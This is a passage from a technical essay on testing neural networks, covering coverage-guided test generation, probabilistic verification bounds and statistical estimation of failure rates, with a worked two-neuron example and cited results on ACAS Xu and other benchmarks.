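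The solver can also show that no input with a given activation pattern reaches a target, whereas a fuzzer would keep searching. For example, no input in the square has h1 above 0.9 and h2 above 0.2, because x1 would have to exceed 1. But the solver examines one pattern at a time, so ruling out a target for the whole network can mean checking a huge number of patterns. Sun and colleagues state that deciding whether any test suite can meet a given requirement is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

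Network size also constrains test generation. In their work on MC/DC for networks, Sun and colleagues used linear programming for small and medium-sized networks and a gradient search for larger ones.

### Searching for several kinds of coverage at once

DeepHunter and many other tools try to raise coverage on one criterion at a time. In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) try to raise three at once: k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage. They argue that the criteria conflict, because a single input cannot take a neuron both outside its training range and into a section of that range. Adding a test to a suite never lowers any of the three scores, so the criteria conflict only when the number of tests is limited. Boundary and strong activation coverage hardly conflict, because a neuron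 that exceeds its upper limit counts towards both.

The method is an evolutionary search. Each candidate is a list of numbers that specifies which areas of an image to alter, whether to change each area's brightness, contrast or blur, and by how much. The search combines and mutates good candidates over 40 rounds of 40 candidates each.

The search compares candidates on all three scores by dominance. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Suppose three candidates would add (3, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1) new units under the three criteria. The first dominates the second, so the search can drop the second. Neither the first nor the third dominates the other, so the search keeps both. Using dominance avoids having to decide how many sections should count as much as one boundary unit.

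Combining changes often produces images that differ too much from the original. When that happens, the best version of the method switches to a tree search that alters one area at a time and continues only if coverage rises. The table shows Li and colleagues' results for the VGG-16 network on ImageNet.

| Method | k-multisection | Boundary | Strong activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| original images | 24.59% | 4.51% | 6.19% |
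| TensorFuzz | 39.98% | 11.43% | 17.66% |
| DeepHunter | 41.06% | 12.33% | 16.76% |
| tree search alone, one criterion at a time | 48.37% | 15.98% | 19.98% |
| many-objective search with tree search | 50% | 17.44% | 19.71% |

The tree search alone gave most of the advantage over the two fuzzers. The many-objective method raised coverage by about 1.5 percentage points on two criteria and lowered it by 0.3 on the third, though it did so in a single run. The guided searches also took longer. On VGG-19, the slowest took nearly 800 minutes, and methods differed by up to almost 250 minutes.

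### Choosing from data that already exist

Testers often have more inputs than they can label. Labeling 10,000 images at ten seconds each takes almost 28 hours, while labeling 500 takes less than an hour and a half. Coverage can help testers choose which inputs to label, because calculating it requires only the network and the inputs, not the labels.

Guo and colleagues distinguish selection, prioritisation and minimisation. Selection picks a subset of inputs to label, prioritisation orders the whole pool so that testers can stop when the budget runs out, and minimisation removes tests from a suite while trying to preserve its effectiveness. A simple way to do any of these is to repeatedly pick the input that covers the most units not yet covered.

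Suppose the range of each neuron in the example network is divided into four equal sections and the pool contains five inputs. If two inputs would cover the same number of new sections, the tester picks the one listed first.

| Input | Section of h1 | Section of h2 | Order of choice | New sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 1st | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 | not chosen | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 1 | 3 | 2nd | 2 |
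| (0.9, 0.9) | 4 | 1 | 3rd | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | not chosen | 0 |

Labelling three inputs gives the same coverage as labelling five, 6 of the 8 sections. But the input left out at the bottom of the table is the only failure in the pool. It falls into the same sections as (0.9, 0.9), which the network handles correctly, and would have been chosen instead if it had come earlier in the list. Selecting inputs by coverage is a safe way to save labels only if inputs that cover the same units either all pass or all fail. Whether it finds more failures than random choice also depends on the task, as Byun's results for digits and driving images showed.

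Nearest-neighbour lookup becomes slow when the pool is large. *TensorFuzz* suggests replacing it with a distance-sensitive Bloom filter, a compact probabilistic record that indicates only whether something similar has occurred before. The filter would be faster but would sometimes classify a new input as familiar. Losing a few inputs this way may not matter when a fuzzer makes millions of mutations, but when a tester is choosing 500 images to label, each such mistake could permanently exclude an unusual image.

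### Retraining on the tests

Developers can add the failures they find to the training data and retrain the network. The new data needs labels, which DeepXplore assigns by majority vote among the networks. If two of three networks classify an image as a 4, the algorithm labels it a 4. This avoids manual labeling, but it adds a wrong label to the training data whenever the majority is wrong.

Pei and colleagues added 100 generated images to the 60,000 training images of three digit classifiers and trained them for five more rounds. They report that accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more, on average, than when they added 100 random or adversarial images. The original networks were already 98.3% to 99.0% accurate on the standard test images. If accuracy was measured on those images, an advantage of 3 percentage points would mean that the comparison network ended at 97% or below, worse than any of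 the originals. The advantage may therefore be partly due to the random or adversarial images lowering accuracy.

The tests can also point to faults in the training data. In another experiment, Pei and colleagues trained one network on correctly labelled digits and a second on the same data with 30% of the nines relabelled as ones. They generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, then searched for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

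Once a network has been retrained on a test input, a correct answer on that input is no longer evidence about how the network handles new inputs. The tester also has to measure any neuron-based coverage again, because retraining changes the weights.

### When coverage becomes the target

In their paper on concolic testing, Sun and colleagues call coverage a "proxy metric" for confidence in a network's safety. Such a proxy can be informative as long as tests are not chosen to maximise it. If a tester draws ten random inputs from the unit square, neuron coverage will almost certainly be 100%, and there is a 78% chance that the tests also include all four activation patterns. The gradient search, which optimised coverage directly, reached the same 100% with two neighbouring points, (0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.6), that include only two patterns.

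Aiming for high coverage can also lead testers to change which neurons they count. DeepXplore reached 100% neuron coverage on all fifteen networks, taking between 6.6 seconds and just over three minutes for each. But for the digit, photograph and driving networks, Pei and colleagues left the fully connected layers out of the calculation because some neurons there were very hard to activate. Leaving out such layers can hide neurons that the search cannot activate, which are among those a tester would most want to know about.

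When two optimised test suites are compared, the one with higher coverage does not always find more failures. On the small LeNet-1 network, Li and colleagues' search achieved higher coverage than DeepHunter on all three criteria, including 86.5% against 84.0% for k-multisection coverage. In a separate count of adversarial examples, their search produced 87 and DeepHunter, guided by k-multisection coverage, produced 101. Li and colleagues suggest that some of DeepHunter's shifted and rotated images no longer had the same meaning, in which case they were not real failures. On the other five networks, their search found more adversarial examples than DeepHunter.

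Testers can guard against this by measuring a generated suite with a criterion that the search did not use. With five sections per neuron, for example, the pair (0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.6) scores only 20%. Reporting the coverage of the seeds, the number of tests and the units excluded from the total also helps. The share of generated tests that fail does not estimate the failure rate in use, because the search chose those inputs for their effect on coverage, not for how often they occur.

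## The case for computing the probability of failure

The case for probabilistic verification is that people who rely on a network need to know how often it will fail in use. An operator can compare a failure probability with an agreed limit, or multiply it by the number of inputs the network will receive to estimate how many failures to expect. A network that fails on 0.4% of inputs will fail about 40 times in 10,000 uses. An operator can't calculate how often a network will fail from knowing that its neuron coverage is 90%.

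A failure probability also depends only on the network's outputs, so rescaling a hidden layer does not affect it, though rescaling can take neuron coverage from 0% to 100%. Two networks for the same task are therefore comparable if they share a requirement and an input distribution.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) objects, as Mangal and colleagues do, that a counterexample does not show how common failures are. Its main example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. One standard safety property fails on 34 of the 45, and a yes-or-no verifier returns the same result for all 34. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) lists exact figures for three of the networks, which violate the property on 0.15%, 1.43%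 and 2.20% of inputs, so a developer could tell which to repair first.

### The problem and an exact answer

Let f be the network and D the input distribution. The quantity of interest is

p = P(f(x) meets the requirement), where x follows D

and the failure probability is 1 − p. Since p is usually too hard to compute exactly, the practical task is to find numbers L and U that provably satisfy L ≤ p ≤ U. The failure probability then lies between 1 − U and 1 − L.

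The example network is small enough for an exact answer. Its failures lie in two small triangles near the corner (1, 1), and because the inputs are uniform on a square of area 1, the area of each triangle is its probability:

- With only h1 on, the failing inputs form a triangle with corners (0.9, 1), (1, 1) and (0.95, 0.95). Its area is 0.1 × 0.05 / 2 = 0.0025.
- With both neurons on, they form a triangle with two sides of 0.05. Its area is 0.05 × 0.05 / 2 = 0.00125.

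The failure probability is 0.0025 + 0.00125 = 0.00375, or about one input in 267, and p is 0.99625.

### Why exact counting is hard

Marzari and colleagues treat the problem as one of counting. They restrict the inputs to a fine grid and define the violation rate as

VR = (grid points that violate the requirement) / (all grid points)

A grid with steps of 0.01 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 points in the unit square. The example network fails on 40 of them, a violation rate of 0.39%, which is close to the exact 0.375%.

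The counting algorithm uses an ordinary yes-or-no verifier to check whether any input in a region fails and whether any passes. If all of them pass or all of them fail, the algorithm is finished with that region. Otherwise it cuts the region in half and repeats both checks on each half. At the end it adds up the sizes of the regions where every input fails.

Finding even one violation is NP-complete, and Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has, and the complete ones are as hard as any in the class. The proof uses an earlier construction that turns logical formulas such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)" into networks. Marzari and colleagues show that each way of making the formula true matches exactly one violating input. A fast method for counting violations could therefore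 also count the solutions of any such formula quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

In their experiments, exact counting took between 196 and 234 minutes for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours. A faster successor later finished on the three ACAS Xu networks mentioned above, taking between 4 hours 35 minutes and 12 hours 21 minutes. Boetius and colleagues point out that the hardness result also applies to probabilistic verification in general but does not determine which problems can be solved in practice. Most methods compute bounds instead of counting exactly.

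### Bounds from two straight-line functions

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, showed how to get such bounds at almost no extra cost from tools built for worst-case proofs. Those tools replace each ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it. Combining the lines through all the layers gives two linear functions of the input with

lower(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ upper(x).

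If the lower function exceeds some value a, the network's output does too, and if the output exceeds a, so does the upper function. Hence

P(lower(x) > a) ≤ P(f(x) > a) ≤ P(upper(x) > a).

The outer two probabilities are easy to compute for many distributions, because they involve only a weighted sum of the inputs.

In the example network, the sum inside h1 lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, ReLU never rises above the line (sum + 1)/2, so h1 is at most (x1 + x2)/2. Since h2 is never negative, y is also at most (x1 + x2)/2. This upper function exceeds 0.9 when x1 + x2 > 1.8, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02, so the failure probability is at most 2%. A worst-case proof with the same function cannot rule out failure, because the function's largest value is 1, which is above the limit of 0.9. The lower function never reaches 0.9, so the method cannot show that the network ever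 fails.

PROVEN applies this to image classifiers with random noise in their input, and computes how much noise a network can tolerate. When Weng and colleagues required the classification to hold with 99.99% probability instead of certainty, the certified amount of noise rose by up to 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones. They call the 99.99% a "confidence level", but it is a probability over the noise, and the bound itself is guaranteed.

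PROVEN's bounds can be loose because the two functions can be far from the network's real output. In the example, the upper bound of 2% is more than five times the true value, and PROVEN has no way to tighten it. Later methods divide the problem into parts, because straight lines fit a ReLU better over a shorter range.

### Following every pattern

ProbStar, a tool from 2023, divides the inputs by activation pattern. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it as their main comparison in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. ProbStar passes a whole set of inputs through the network and splits the set whenever a neuron could be either on or off. In the example network, the split at h1 would cut the square in two and the split at h2 would cut each half in two, leaving the four triangles. The network has a single linear formula on each piece,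 so the tool can find the part of each piece that breaks the requirement and add up the probabilities of those parts, as in the calculation by hand.

A network with 300 hidden neurons, such as an ACAS Xu network, can have a huge number of pieces. ProbStar can drop pieces whose probability is below a cut-off, and their combined probability then becomes the gap between L and U. The approach also requires ReLU, because other activation functions don't divide the inputs into regions with linear formulas.

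### Branch and bound

The method of Boetius and colleagues divides the inputs into boxes. It starts with one box that contains every input and computes a lower and an upper bound on the output within it. If the bounds show that all inputs in a box pass, the method adds the box's probability to L. If they show that all of them fail, it subtracts the box's probability from U. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats these steps on each part. The probability of a box is easy to calculate. If the input variables are independent, it is the product of the probabilities that each variable lies within its range in the box.

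The simplest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which carries the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity through the network. For the example network and a box with x1 from a to b and x2 from c to d,

largest possible y = ReLU(b + d − 1) − ReLU(a − d)

smallest possible y = ReLU(a + c − 1) − ReLU(b − c)

The table shows what happens when each round splits every undecided square into four equal ones.

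| Round | Side of new squares | Proved to pass | Proved to fail | Undecided | Failure probability lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.7500 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0 and 0.2500 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.9375 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 and 0.0625 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.9844 | 0 | 0.0156 | 0 and 0.0156 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.9883 | 0 | 0.0117 | 0 and 0.0117 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.9912 | 0.0020 | 0.0068 | 0.0020 and 0.0088 |

Progress slows in round 4 partly because interval arithmetic is crude. One of the squares it cannot decide has x1 between 0.9375 and 1 and x2 between 0.875 and 0.9375. Both neurons are on throughout this square, so y = 2·x2 − 1, which is at most 0.875, and every input passes. But interval arithmetic combines the largest h1 with the smallest h2, even though they occur at different corners, and gets an upper bound of 0.9375. CROWN, a tool that uses linear functions like those in PROVEN, accounts for both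 neurons depending on the same inputs and can decide this square. With CROWN, the range after round 5 narrows to between 0.0020 and 0.0068.

Boetius and colleagues use CROWN for the bounds and always work on the boxes with the highest probability. To decide which side of a box to split, they try each one with interval arithmetic and pick the one that seems to improve the bounds most. They prove that L and U are valid at every step, and that both converge on the true probability as long as inputs that land exactly on the limit have probability zero and the method sometimes splits the longest side. Their software does not account for rounding errors, so its bounds are certain only up to those errors.

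The bounds L and U are valid throughout, so a user can stop at any time. On ACAS Xu network 4-3, the method bounded the violation rate between 0.17% and 2.92% after 10 seconds, between 0.61% and 2.26% after a minute, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. The exact counter took 8 hours 46 minutes to compute the rate of 1.43%.

The method can also check requirements that combine several probabilities. Demographic parity, a fairness standard, requires that people in a disadvantaged group receive a favourable decision almost as often as people in an advantaged group, for example at least 80% as often. Suppose the method proves that the favourable rate is between 0.40 and 0.44 for the disadvantaged group and between 0.48 and 0.50 for the advantaged one. The ratio is then at least 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, so the network meets the standard.

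Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark for such questions, MiniACSIncome, from US census data. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the task is to determine whether they satisfy demographic parity with respect to sex. The easiest version has one input variable and the hardest has eight, with 2.4 billion possible combinations of values. The method solved each version with up to seven variables in less than 30 minutes, but did not finish the eight-variable version within an hour.

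*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead of inputs. In the example network, it could first separate the inputs with h1 off, where the network cannot fail, and then split the rest by whether h2 is on. The network is linear on each part, so these two splits give the exact answer, whereas boxes can only approximate the slanting edge of the failure region. However, the parts are no longer boxes, and their probabilities are slow to calculate when there are many inputs. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated the probabilities from random samples, so their published results are confidence bounds rather than guaranteed bounds.

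### Cutting boxes along the boundary

Splitting boxes in half ignores where the failures are. If the bounds on y within a box were exact, three well-placed cuts would bound the example network's failure probability more tightly than the five rounds in the table. A cut at x2 = 0.95 separates a box with probability 0.95 in which every input passes. In the remaining strip, a cut at x1 = 0.9 separates another passing box, with probability 0.045. A cut at x1 = 0.95 then leaves one box in which all inputs fail, except on an edge with probability zero, and one mixed box. These two boxes each have probability 0.0025, so the failure probability lies between 0.0025 and 0.005.

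Li and colleagues look for such cuts automatically. They call their boxes probabilistic hulls and assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Since such inputs have no upper or lower limit, the method starts with a box large enough to contain more than 99.999% of the probability. It then repeats these steps:

1. **Choose a box.** The method takes the undecided box with the highest probability.
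2. **Sample near the boundary.** It runs the network on random inputs from the box. If some pass and others fail, it discards most of those whose output is far from the safety limit and keeps those close to it.
3. **Build a regression tree.** This standard statistical model divides the box with a series of cuts, each at one value of one input, so that the outputs within each part are as similar as possible.
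4. **Prove each part.** CROWN computes bounds on the output for every part, and the method marks the part as safe, unsafe or undecided.
5. **Add up the probabilities.** L is the total for the safe boxes, and U is 1 minus the total for the unsafe ones. Undecided boxes go back into the pool.

In the third step, the tree chooses the cut that minimises

(n₁ × variance₁ + n₂ × variance₂) / Lᵅ

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of samples on the two sides, the variances measure how much the outputs on each side differ, and α is a setting. Here L is not the lower bound but the spread of the samples along the input being cut. Dividing by it favours cuts across the long sides of a box, which prevents thin slices.

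The result is a guaranteed bound even though the method uses random samples, because the samples only affect where the cuts fall and CROWN proves each box separately. An unlucky sample leads to poorly placed boxes and a wide gap.

### What the hull method achieved

Li and colleagues ran the method on nine of the ACAS Xu networks. The table gives the bounds on the probability of a safe output for five of them, with running times on parallel hardware.

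| Network | Hull method | Time | ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.9847 to 1.0000 | 47 s | 0.9337 to 0.9972 | 316 s |
| 2-2 | 0.9241 to 0.9916 | 241 s | 0.8925 to 0.9804 | 430 s |
| 2-9 | 0.9540 to 0.9999 | 249 s | 0.8796 to 0.9997 | 747 s |
| 3-7 | 0.9236 to 0.9999 | 386 s | 0.9116 to 0.9977 | 465 s |
| 5-3 | 0.9734 to 1.0000 | 81 s | 0.9540 to 1.0000 | 145 s |

The hull method had the narrower range and the shorter running time on all nine networks. It was faster partly because it ran on a graphics processor, while ProbStar can use only ordinary processors. Even without parallel computing, the hull method was faster on every network, by a factor of almost 23 on network 1-6.

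ProbStar had the tighter upper bound on the safe probability for eight of the nine networks, and the two methods tied on the ninth. The difference matters most on network 1-6, where the hull method left open the possibility that the network never fails, while ProbStar proved that it fails with a probability of at least 0.28%. Both methods' bounds are guaranteed, so a user can combine them. Doing so puts the safe probability of network 1-6 between 0.9847 and 0.9972, a narrower range than either method gives alone.

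Network 1-6 also makes the method look better than the other eight networks do. Li and colleagues tried 250 combinations of settings on network 1-6 and used the best one for all nine networks. The gap between the bounds is 0.015 on network 1-6 and between 0.027 and 0.076 on the others. The gaps remain because the method stops when no undecided box has a probability above 0.00001, so a gap of 0.015 means more than 1,500 boxes are still undecided.

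Results were much weaker for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The requirement is that the thrusters must not worsen an existing tilt. Over two networks and two versions of the requirement, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65 for the hull method and from 0.36 to 0.83 for ProbStar. A gap of 0.65 leaves the probability of failure largely undetermined. The hull method took between 13 and 34 seconds on parallel hardware and stopped at boxes with a probability of 0.001, so a longer run with a finer cut-off would presumably narrow the gap.

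The comparison with branch and bound is less informative. Li and colleagues report that branch and bound exceeded a two-hour limit on all nine ACAS Xu networks, and they give no bounds for it. But branch and bound maintains valid bounds throughout its run, so it still had some when time ran out. Their baseline was also a basic version that always halves the longest side of a box. They did report its bounds in a separate test on networks with a different activation function, where its gaps after at most 30 minutes were between 0.016 and 0.232, compared with 0.014 to 0.078 for the hull method.

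In Boetius and colleagues' experiments, a better version of branch and bound reached gaps of about 0.016 after one minute and below 0.007 after one hour on three ACAS Xu networks, using an old desktop computer without a graphics processor. These figures look better than those of the hull method but are not directly comparable, because they concern other networks and assume uniform rather than Gaussian inputs. The safety property also seems to differ. Boetius and colleagues use a property from Marzari and colleagues, who describe it as ruling out a maximal score for the advice "clear of conflict", whereas Li and colleagues count an output as unsafe when that score is minimal.

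### Does the approach scale?

One objection is that these networks are tiny, and the number of inputs is a particular problem for methods that use boxes. Near the boundary between passing and failing inputs, boxes remain undecided however small they are. Halving every side roughly halves the undecided probability but multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(d − 1), where d is the number of inputs. The factor is 2 for the example network, 16 for ACAS Xu and 256 for the rocket controller. A small colour image from CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers, so no computer could process the resulting number of boxes. Placing the cuts well reduces the number of boxes, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method still has this problem in the worst case.

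The number of neurons may matter less than the number of inputs. On the version of MiniACSIncome with four input variables, Boetius and colleagues tried networks with up to 10,000 neurons in one layer and others with up to ten layers, and the running time hardly changed. They add that the larger networks were no better at the task, so their boundaries may have been no more complicated. The result might not hold where a large network has learned something that a small one cannot. Still, many controllers have only a few inputs, which makes it more feasible to compute a guaranteed bound for them.

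Splitting on neurons helps when there are many inputs. Wang and Tsiotras gave each method two minutes to determine whether a network gives the right answer with at least 95% probability when Gaussian noise affects its input. The table shows the share of cases each method settled. For BaB-prob, it shows the result of the better of two versions.

| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob |
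|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| a language benchmark | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
| handwritten digits, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| handwritten digits, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Splitting inputs works best for networks with five inputs, and splitting neurons works best for those with 30 or more. Wang and Tsiotras estimated BaB-prob's probabilities by sampling, though they put their confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases. The image results are narrower than those for ACAS Xu. They cover noise added to one particular image, not the range of images a camera would record, so even a perfect score would not give the probability of failure in use.

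### Who chooses the distribution?

The other main objection is that the failure probability depends on the input distribution, which someone has to supply. If both inputs of the example network are uniform on [0.5, 1] instead of [0, 1], the failure probability is 0.015, four times as high. If they are uniform on [0, 0.9], it is zero. A guaranteed bound holds only for the distribution it assumes, so a correct proof can still be misleading if that distribution is wrong.

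Defenders can reply that every claim about how often something fails assumes a distribution, and that this approach at least makes the assumption explicit, so others can challenge it. The method of Boetius and colleagues works with any distribution for which the probability of a box has an exact formula, including mixtures and Bayesian networks, which can represent dependent inputs. For MiniACSIncome, they fitted a Bayesian network to the census data instead of assuming that age, education and working hours are independent. Li and colleagues handle only Gaussian inputs, which they justify by noting that Gaussians are a popular model of noise. A Gaussian is reasonable for sensor errors but less so for the positions and speeds of aircraft that happen to meet.

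Much of the work can also be reused if the distribution changes. Whether every input in a box passes depends only on the network and the requirement, so a new distribution just changes how probable each box is. In the example, all the failing and undecided squares after round 5 lie in the top right quarter of the unit square. If the inputs turn out to be uniform on [0.5, 1], each of these squares becomes four times as probable. We can then calculate that the failure probability lies between 0.008 and 0.035 without analysing the network again. The range is wider because the undecided squares are now more probable, but further splitting can narrow it. Someone who is unsure of the distribution can repeat this for several plausible ones and report the worst result.

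## Estimating the probability of failure from random tests

Testers can also estimate the probability of failure by running the network on random inputs and counting the failures. This requires no access to the weights and works for any type of network with any number of inputs. The result is a confidence bound rather than a guaranteed bound, meaning that if testers repeated the procedure many times, the bound would be wrong in at most a stated share of the repetitions.

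### What a series of passed tests proves

Suppose a network fails on a random input with probability p. The probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a series becomes, and the 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which its probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

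| Tests, all passed | Upper limit on the failure probability | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 798 | 0.375% | 0.376% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% |

The example network fails with probability 0.00375. A tester needs 798 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, because 0.99625⁷⁹⁸ is just under 0.05. With 100 tests, the tester has a 69% chance of seeing no failures, and would then correctly report that the failure probability is at most 2.95%. The chance of seeing no failures drops to 5% with 798 tests, but the tester would then report a limit of 0.3747%, which is wrong because it is slightly below the true value. The 95% describes how often the method is right over many repetitions, not the probability that this network meets the limit.

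A tester who sees failures can still calculate an upper bound, but it is higher. For large n, it is about 4.7/n after one failure and 7.8/n after three. On average, 798 tests of the example network produce three failures. With three failures, the best estimate is 3/798, or 0.38%, and the upper bound is 0.97%.

The calculation assumes that the tester draws the inputs independently from the operational profile, fixes the number of tests in advance and recognises every failure. It also applies to only one version of the network, so developers who retrain it after a failure need a new series of tests.

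### The cost of showing one failure in a billion

To show with 95% confidence that a network fails on at most one input in a billion, a tester needs about three billion random tests without a failure. A person who took ten seconds to judge each output would need about 950 years of uninterrupted work. If a program can judge the outputs, testing may take very little time. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues ran ten billion random inputs through a small network in about three minutes (*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, 2018).

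Targets for safety-critical systems are usually much stricter, because they apply to hours of operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. Its mean time to failure must therefore be about 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take 1,141,550 years on average to appear with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Reaching 95% confidence through tests without a failure would take three times as long.

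A flight controller that receives ten inputs per second processes 360,000 of them on such a mission. The failure probability per input must therefore be below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, which requires about 10¹⁵ passed tests. At the speed Webb and colleagues reached, these tests would take less than eight months. But a real-time program has an internal state that depends on earlier inputs, so testing it on isolated inputs is not enough. Butler and Finelli also point out that deciding whether an answer is correct often makes a test slower than real operation. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input per day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years.

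They examine two shortcuts and reject both. The first is to extrapolate from how the failure probability falls during debugging. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The second is to run several separately written programs and multiply their failure probabilities. This works only if the programs fail independently, and no experiment can establish independence for such rare failures.

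Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that we can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic and argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. These views are compatible, because a modest target of one failure in 10,000 inputs takes only about 30,000 tests.

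When the target failure rate is very low, the input distribution becomes as much of a problem as the number of tests. If testers overlook a situation that occurs once in a million inputs and always causes a failure, the real failure rate is a thousand times a target of one in a billion.

### Why tests chosen for coverage give no failure rate

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, distinguish debug testing, which looks for inputs that cause errors, from operational testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. Coverage-guided tools do debug testing, so the share of their tests that fail can be far above or far below the failure rate in use.

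The gradient search that started at (0.6, 0.7) visited five inputs, and only the last one failed. This failure rate of 20% is more than 50 times the true rate. Other sets of tests can underestimate the rate. The ten tests along the edge x1 = 1 that reached full k-multisection coverage all passed. Suppose a fuzzer makes 10,000 variations of them, changing each input by less than 0.01, and these all pass too. Putting 10,000 into the formula would give an upper limit of 0.03%, less than a twelfth of the true failure probability. The formula does not apply, because the variations are not independent draws from the unit square.

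Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimised test can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others because the optimiser searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck.

### Coverage units as strata

Coverage units can still help to estimate a failure rate if testers treat them as strata, which are groups of inputs with known probabilities. The tester draws random inputs within each stratum and weights the results:

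estimated failure probability = w₁ × (f₁/n₁) + w₂ × (f₂/n₂) + …

where wᵢ is the probability of stratum i, nᵢ the number of tests in it and fᵢ the number that fail. The weights correct for strata that receive more or fewer tests than their share, so the estimate is right on average however the tester distributes the tests. Its variance is

w₁² × p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂² × p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …

where pᵢ is the true failure probability in stratum i. The estimate is most precise when each stratum consists almost entirely of passing inputs or almost entirely of failing ones. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimate, which is the square root of the variance, for 800 tests of the example network.

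| How the tester distributes 800 tests | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| at random over the whole square | 0.216 |
| 200 in each of the four triangles | 0.216 |
| 400 in each of the two triangles where h1 is on | 0.152 |
| 400 where h1 exceeds 0.9, 400 elsewhere | 0.011 |

Dividing the inputs by activation pattern hardly improves the estimate, because failures are rare in all four triangles. Dividing them at h1 = 0.9 works much better, because the stratum above 0.9 has a probability of only 0.005 but 75% of its inputs fail. Simple random sampling would need about 400 times as many tests to be equally precise.

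The last two rows are valid only if the other strata contain no failures, which sampling alone cannot establish. After 400 passed tests in the region where h1 is at most 0.9, the failure probability there could still be as high as 0.75%. For this network, a proof can rule out those failures, because y = h1 − h2 and h2 is never negative, so y can exceed 0.9 only if h1 does. The tester can therefore put all 800 tests into the small stratum.

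### Choosing a sample that matches the data in use

In a real application, testers can estimate the probability of each unit from unlabelled data collected in use. Li and colleagues consider the case where such data are plentiful but labels are expensive. Their example is a hospital that wants to know how accurate a network will be on its own patients' scans, where labelling a scan correctly may require a biopsy.

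Li and colleagues first tried strata based on the network's confidence in its answers. The 80% of inputs with the highest confidence received 20% of the tests, and the next 10% and the last 10% received 40% each. On digit classifiers trained with correct labels, the estimate's variance was between 0.20 and 0.38 times that of simple random sampling. They then trained new networks on data in which the labels of two digits, such as eights and zeros, were swapped. For these networks, the variance was 2.9 to 3.8 times that of random sampling. The method therefore fails when testers most need a reliable estimate, because a badly trained network can be confident and wrong.

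Their main method uses the last hidden layer, which they expect to be more stable than the final answers. It divides each neuron's range into 20 sections, as k-multisection coverage does, but it does not try to reach every section. It looks for a sample in which each section occurs about as often as in the full dataset. It measures the mismatch by the average cross-entropy over the m neurons of the layer:

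CE = −(1/m) × sum over neurons and sections of P(section in all data) × log P(section in the sample)

The cross-entropy is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The algorithm starts with 30 random inputs. At each step it draws 300 random groups of five inputs and adds the group that gives the lowest cross-entropy. When the sample is large enough, testers label it and calculate the share of correct answers. There are no strata to weight, because the sample already has the right proportions.

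Li and colleagues show that if every section were equally probable, the best sample would spread its tests evenly over all of them, which also scores well on a coverage criterion. Coverage thus corresponds to a special case in which the tester ignores how often each section occurs.

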